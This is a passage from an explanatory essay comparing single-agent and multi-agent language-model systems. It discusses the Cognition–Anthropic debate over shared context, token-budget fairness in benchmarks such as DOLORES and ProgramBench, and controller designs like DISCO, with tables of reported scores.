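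|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds, facts about an invented world | 34.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| PhantomWiki, relationships between invented people | 37.3 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| DeepSearchQA, research on the web | 24.1 | 13.9 | 11.7 |
| Oolong-real, counting in long transcripts | 13.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The researchers report that removing the examples cut the average score by 70 per cent, from about 27 points to 8. They conclude that current models need people to work out how to divide a task. That may be right for this model, but the examples also showed it how to write DOLORES programs. On SynthWorlds, an agent that had its own examples but did not divide the task scored 28, while DOLORES without examples scored 4. This suggests that removing the examples harmed more than the model's ability to plan.

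### The dispute over shared context

In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice about teams of *agents* within a day of each other. An agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop and uses tools such as web search or a code editor. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), in which its co-founder Walden Yan argued that most people should not try to build teams of agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described a product that depends on such a team.

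Yan objects that splitting a task loses information. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with him, compares this to a game of telephone. My Weird Prompts' *Making Multi-Agent AI Actually Work* retells his example, in which agents build a copy of the video game *Flappy Bird*. One agent builds a background in the style of *Super Mario Bros.*, and another builds a bird that doesn't match. Both agents followed their briefs, but neither brief mentioned the game's style, so each agent chose it alone. The worker who booked the electrician for Wednesday made the same kind of mistake. According to the summary *Cognition / Devin*, Yan wants agents to share the full record of their work instead of single messages.

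In Anthropic's system, a lead agent plans the research and sends out other agents to search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the searchers, the team did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent failed because it searched one step at a time, while the team divided up the work. This task is easy to split because each company's board can be looked up separately.

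The 90.2 per cent figure comes from an unequal comparison, because a team typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens. A single agent with the same token allowance, or several agents working separately and then voting, might have closed part of the gap.

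Anthropic had also run into the problem Yan described. When its lead agent told three searchers only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while the other two both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The lead agent now has to give each searcher an objective, an answer format, suitable sources and clear limits. It cannot redirect the searchers once they have started, and they cannot consult each other.

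The companies disagree less than their titles suggest. Anthropic accepts that teams are a poor fit for work in which the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, such as most coding. Yan returned to the subject ten months later in *Multi-Agents* (2026). According to eChai Ventures' *Should I build one agent or a team of agents working together?*, his rule now is that extra agents can research or review as long as only one agent writes. That seems sensible, because a lead agent can compare conflicting reports from two searchers, but two conflicting pieces of code may not run together. A searcher can still leave out the fact that mattered, as the crowd workers did with the stock exchange.

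### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

DOLORES used about 13 times as many tokens as the systems it competed with, so its developers repeated the comparison with more equal spending. On each benchmark they ran the strongest rival several times, until it had used at least as many tokens, and took a majority vote:

| Benchmark (scores out of 100) | Strongest rival | Runs | One run | Majority vote | DOLORES |
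|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds | Single agent that writes code | 3 | 31.3 | 33.7 | 34.6 |
| PhantomWiki | Single agent that writes code | 10 | 26.6 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| DeepSearchQA | Manager with search agents | 3 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| Oolong-real | Model that calls itself on parts of the text | 4 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 13.2 |

Only the first two rows compare splitting with a single agent. The difference is less than one point on SynthWorlds, within the margin of error, and twelve points on PhantomWiki. The third row is doubtful because the competing system had scored 23.0 in an earlier run.

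PhantomWiki's questions suit splitting because many of them are chains of lookups. One asks for the friend of the daughter-in-law of a person born on a certain date. An ordinary single agent found the person, saw no entry for a daughter-in-law, and gave up. DOLORES looked up his son, then the son's wife, then her friend. Each search needed only the name found in the previous one. Voting across separate runs did not fix the single agent's failures, because the runs tended to fail in similar ways.

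Coding is a harder test because both companies had doubts about using teams for it. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) used ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The score is the share of hidden tests on which the new program behaves like the original. Each system could make up to 1,200 model calls per program, including the calls of all team members. Two of the systems had a *controller*, a model that hands out work to coding agents. One controller decided each move in a single call using the whole history of the run, while the other worked in stages from a short summary.

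| System | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE Agent, a simple single agent | 42.0% | 57.6% | 64.7% |
| The model maker's own coding agent | not tested | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| Controller with the full history | 46.9% | 63.7% | 65.3% |
| Controller with a summary and stages | 48.7% | 71.5% | 67.2% |

The staged team beat Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by 13.5 points with GPT-5.5, but beat Claude Code by only 1.7 points with Opus 4.8. So a team can succeed even when the parts of a task depend on each other. However, each agent in these teams received the full task and could read the files that others had written, which is much of what Yan had asked for.

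The two controllers had the same limit on calls but did not use the same number. With GPT-5.5, the controller with the full history stopped after about 18 per cent of its calls, while the staged version used nearly all of them or slightly more. Some calls were also much longer than others. With Opus 4.8 and a limit of 400 calls, the staged controller scored 56.6 per cent, against 62.7 for the controller with the full history, because its planning used up calls that the coding agents could have had. Stopping early does not fully explain the results, since with Opus 4.8 the controller with the full history roughly doubled its calls as the limit rose to 1,200 but gained less than three points.

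### Controllers that choose what each worker sees

*DISCO* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives the workers far less. The system cuts a long text into pieces of about 4,000 tokens and gives each to a small model. A larger model, the driver, never reads the text. It sends all the workers simple requests, such as to find a person's date of birth, and combines their answers. If the facts aren't enough, it plans another round, up to ten in all. A text of a million tokens requires about 250 workers, and each may have to answer again whenever the driver sends a new request.

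Ought's readers faced much the same arrangement, and the comparison with other ways of dividing a text shows how much depends on being able to ask again. These are the scores with Qwen3-14B, before any special training of the driver:

| How the system reads | LongBench v2, medium texts | LongBench v2, long texts | ∞Bench, whole books |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model reads the text | 42.3 | 38.9 | 63.3 |
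| Workers read in turn and pass on a summary | 23.3 | 36.1 | 44.1 |
| Workers extract facts once, then a model merges them | 31.1 | 33.7 | 48.8 |
| DISCO | 41.8 | 48.7 | 64.7 |

Two of the three teams did worse than one model reading alone. The third, DISCO, did about as well as the single model on medium-length texts and beat it by almost ten points on long ones. But the long texts exceeded the single model's limit of 128,000 tokens, which put that model at a disadvantage.

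Chen and colleagues have the driver do all the reasoning that connects different pieces, because small workers often cannot handle questions with several steps. The workers only look things up. This suits a question that depends on dates and names. It would probably fail on the review about Ruth, because the paragraph was favourable as a whole but no single sentence was, so no worker would have a fact to send back.

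In each cycle, the staged controller in Dahal and colleagues' system updates its summary and lists things the workers could do next. It makes this list without being told the remaining budget, so that it doesn't dismiss an idea too early because it would use much of it. It then weighs the options against the budget and sends out instructions. For example, if a proof looks sound except for one lemma, the controller can send it to one worker to check only that lemma, and ask another to start afresh without seeing any earlier attempt. The controller has to choose what to leave out, because a worker that has read a failed proof may repeat it.

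The overview also helped the controller judge the results. On 30 difficult proof problems, workers using Gemini 3.1 Pro rated their confidence in their own answers. These ratings ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, while the controller's verdicts did so 88 per cent of the time. A second reader might judge a proof better than the worker who wrote it even without an overview, and the gap was smaller with the other two models.

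The controller did not need to see everything. On the longest proof runs, the history that the other controller reread before each decision grew to more than a million characters, while the staged controller's summary stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands. The staged version still scored higher in all twelve comparisons across four benchmarks, though by only 0.4 points in one comparison. The two systems differed in several ways, so the summary may not be the reason for the higher scores. Because both systems had a controller, the experiment does not show how the workers would have done without one.

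Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one controller has its own risks. A wrong judgement can mislead every later worker or cause good work to be set aside and never read again. On chess problems the staged controller did worse than its rival, apparently because it kept reconsidering answers that were already right. Its summary also leaves out details. The full version stays in storage, so a detail that becomes important later can be recovered, but only if the controller looks for it.
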